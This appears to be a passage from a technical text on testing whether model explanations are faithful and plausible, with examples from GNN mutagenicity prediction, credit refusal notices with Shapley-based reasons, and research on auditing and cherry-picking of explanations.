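
The developer first writes down what the highlight is meant to show, which here is that the GNN would give the molecule a much lower probability without this nitro group. This is a claim about necessity, so a high sufficiency score wouldn't support it. The developer also sets the pass mark in advance. Removing the group must lower the probability more than removing a random highlight of the same size does in at least 95 per cent of cases.

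The removal method has to suit both the claim and the comparison. Proszewska and colleagues replaced marked atoms with carbon, which worked well for testing whether a GNN needed a boron atom. But many random highlights will fall on carbon atoms, and replacing carbon with carbon changes nothing, so the comparison would be biased towards the nitro group. The developer therefore deletes the marked atoms and their bonds in every case. Deletion can leave an impossible molecule, so a sensible second check is to replace the nitro group with a hydrogen atom, which gives a chemically possible one.

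Each random highlight should consist of three connected atoms, because deleting scattered atoms would damage the molecule in a different way. A molecule with about 30 atoms has only a few dozen connected trios, so the developer can test them all. Suppose 50 of them don't overlap the nitro group. Deleting the nitro group lowers the probability from 0.91 to 0.38, and only one of the 50 trios lowers it further when deleted, so the highlight passes. The pertinence score from Nerini and colleagues makes a similar comparison after each successive removal. The developer then repeats the test on many other molecules, because one success is little evidence about the explainer.

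Next, toxicologists grade 60 pictures of different molecules in a random order. The explainer produced 20 of the highlights, another 20 are random trios of connected atoms, and the last 20 come from a program that marks groups on a list of known toxic structures without using the GNN. The toxicologists don't know which are which and don't see the test results. They judge whether the marked atoms would be a sensible reason to suspect the compound, not whether the GNN used them. Bolukbasi and colleagues hid random examples among real ones in their study of BERT, but including the list-based highlights is a new suggestion. The controls for belief bias described earlier are still worth using.

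Suppose the toxicologists approve 14 of the explainer's highlights, 6 of the random ones and 18 from the list. Their approval of 6 random highlights shows how readily they find a reason for something arbitrary. A real explainer's mistakes may look more convincing than random atoms, so the toxicologists could mistakenly approve those more often. Their approval of 18 highlights from the list shows that they can approve a highlight that has no connection to the GNN.

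For each of the explainer's highlights, the developer now has a test result and a judgement, which can combine in four ways.

**Plausible and faithful.** The GNN depends on the nitro group, and toxicologists think it should. The developer can report this as a reason for the prediction. But the GNN may still use the group too crudely, so the developer should check whether it mislabels non-mutagenic molecules that have a nitro group on a benzene ring.

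**Plausible but not faithful.** If the molecule contains a second nitro group, the developer should delete both together. If the probability falls, the highlight was incomplete. If the probability doesn't fall, nobody should present the nitro group as the GNN's reason, even if the toxicologists find it convincing.

An explanation can be faithful but not plausible. Suppose the explainer marks part of a carbon chain, and the GNN's predicted probability of mutagenicity falls when the developer deletes that part. The developer should first repeat the test with another removal method, in case the GNN was reacting to a broken molecule. If the result holds, the toxicologists have to decide whether the chain could be an unfamiliar cause of mutagenicity or is only correlated with it in this dataset. New laboratory results for similar compounds could settle this. If it is only a correlation, the developer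 should fix the GNN and keep the explainer.

When a highlight fails a faithfulness measure, the developer should discard it and try another explainer. The failure doesn't show what the GNN used, and there may be no part of the graph to highlight, as when a GNN predicts "non-mutagenic" by default.

### How purpose narrows the choice of measure

In the mutagenicity example, the developer chose the claim. In other settings, laws and institutions restrict that choice. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. A notice must give the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and the official interpretation of the rules says these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so a merely plausible reason is not enough. But the rules don't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, and measures of faithfulness can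 rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

Their example is a procedure proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. It groups related information into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

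The purpose of the notice helps settle which reference profile to use. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrate their method with a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on each measure, while Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval line. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and the official interpretation lists comparison with applicants at or just above the passing score as one acceptable method. Notices are also meant to show people where they fell short, and compared with an excellent applicant, a person may fall short on nearly everything, including things that would not have prevented approval.

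The purpose doesn't determine how to handle factors that interact. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
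| High use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than correcting either named factor.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't a full solution either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter, as with "superb" and "moving" earlier. In the table, credit history and credit use have the largest individual effects, but correcting both lowers the log-odds by only 4, the same as correcting one. Correcting credit use and missed payments would lower them by 7. A lender could choose the pair with the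 largest combined effect, but applicants can't change every factor equally easily, and the law doesn't define "principal" this way.

Shanklin and colleagues don't resolve how to treat interactions, and they leave for future work how to score each comparison and combine the scores. Their case shows that a purpose can rule out some measures but still leave more than one to choose from.

### What an outside reviewer can check

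The tests described so far require running the model on altered inputs. A rejected applicant usually can't do this, and neither can a campaign group that has only collected the decisions and explanations applicants received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, examine how much such a group could verify.

They treat an explanation of the decision on applicant $x$ as a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the model $f$ within some region $R_x$ around that applicant. A gradient, for example, implies a linear rule for similar applicants. The error of the explanation is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree:

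$$L(E, f, x) = \Pr_{x'}\left[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\right]$$

To estimate this error, the group needs other applicants from the same region. If the region covers one applicant in a million, the group would need about a million cases to expect one from that region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases required grows roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest region. With too few cases, every auditing method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and explainer.

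The regions can be extremely small when a model uses many features. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or has a region containing at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than a billionth of the data.

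These are worst-case results for models with two outputs, and they don't cover Shapley values. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also prove that auditing is feasible when the regions are reasonably large, which can happen in tables with few features. Even then, a successful audit only shows that the explanations match the model locally, and the explanations could still mislead in other ways. For complex models, the researchers see no way forward except to give auditors more access. Even letting an auditor submit altered applications would help, because it would make removal tests possible.

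*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial answer for lenders that want to keep their models secret. The lender first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each decision, it sends a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced the decision and that the lender correctly ran the agreed explainer, a version of LIME. LIME relies on random samples. The lender and the applicant each contribute a random number to generate them, so the lender can't pick samples that give a convenient explanation. With standard LIME and networks with two layers of 16 units, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to create and 0.12 seconds to check.

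This prevents a lender from explaining one model while using another. It doesn't prevent the lender from training a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations, as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge. A proof that LIME ran correctly also doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to the model.

Even a faithful explanation can be uninformative. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the recipient can already infer from the decision and their assumptions about the model. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, Shapley values are uninformative, because a tree can match the explanation at one point and do almost anything elsewhere. Collecting many explanations doesn't help, but the explanations become informative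 if the recipient knows that the tree is shallow.

The standard is strict because it counts only behaviour that the recipient can rule out with certainty. A recipient might reasonably consider the strangest trees unlikely, but Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments for later work. The proofs also cover only tabular data. The practical lesson is that a lender should tell applicants something about how simple or stable its model is, as well as giving them the explanation.

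Even an auditor with full access to the procedure may miss selective reporting. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied explanations that state what change would reverse a decision. In their example, a lender tells a rejected woman that she needed a higher income and two more years of work, but hides that the model would have accepted her if she had been a man. The lender can generate many explanations, choose a harmless one and announce a ranking rule under which it comes first. In their experiments, the ordinary variation between valid explanations was often larger than the effect of cherry-picking, so auditors could rarely detect the cherry-picking. Their results don't directly cover highlights, but a lender could also choose among several explainers or cut-offs after seeing the highlights they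 produce. Hinns and colleagues recommend standard, reproducible procedures instead of relying on auditors to catch cherry-picking afterwards.
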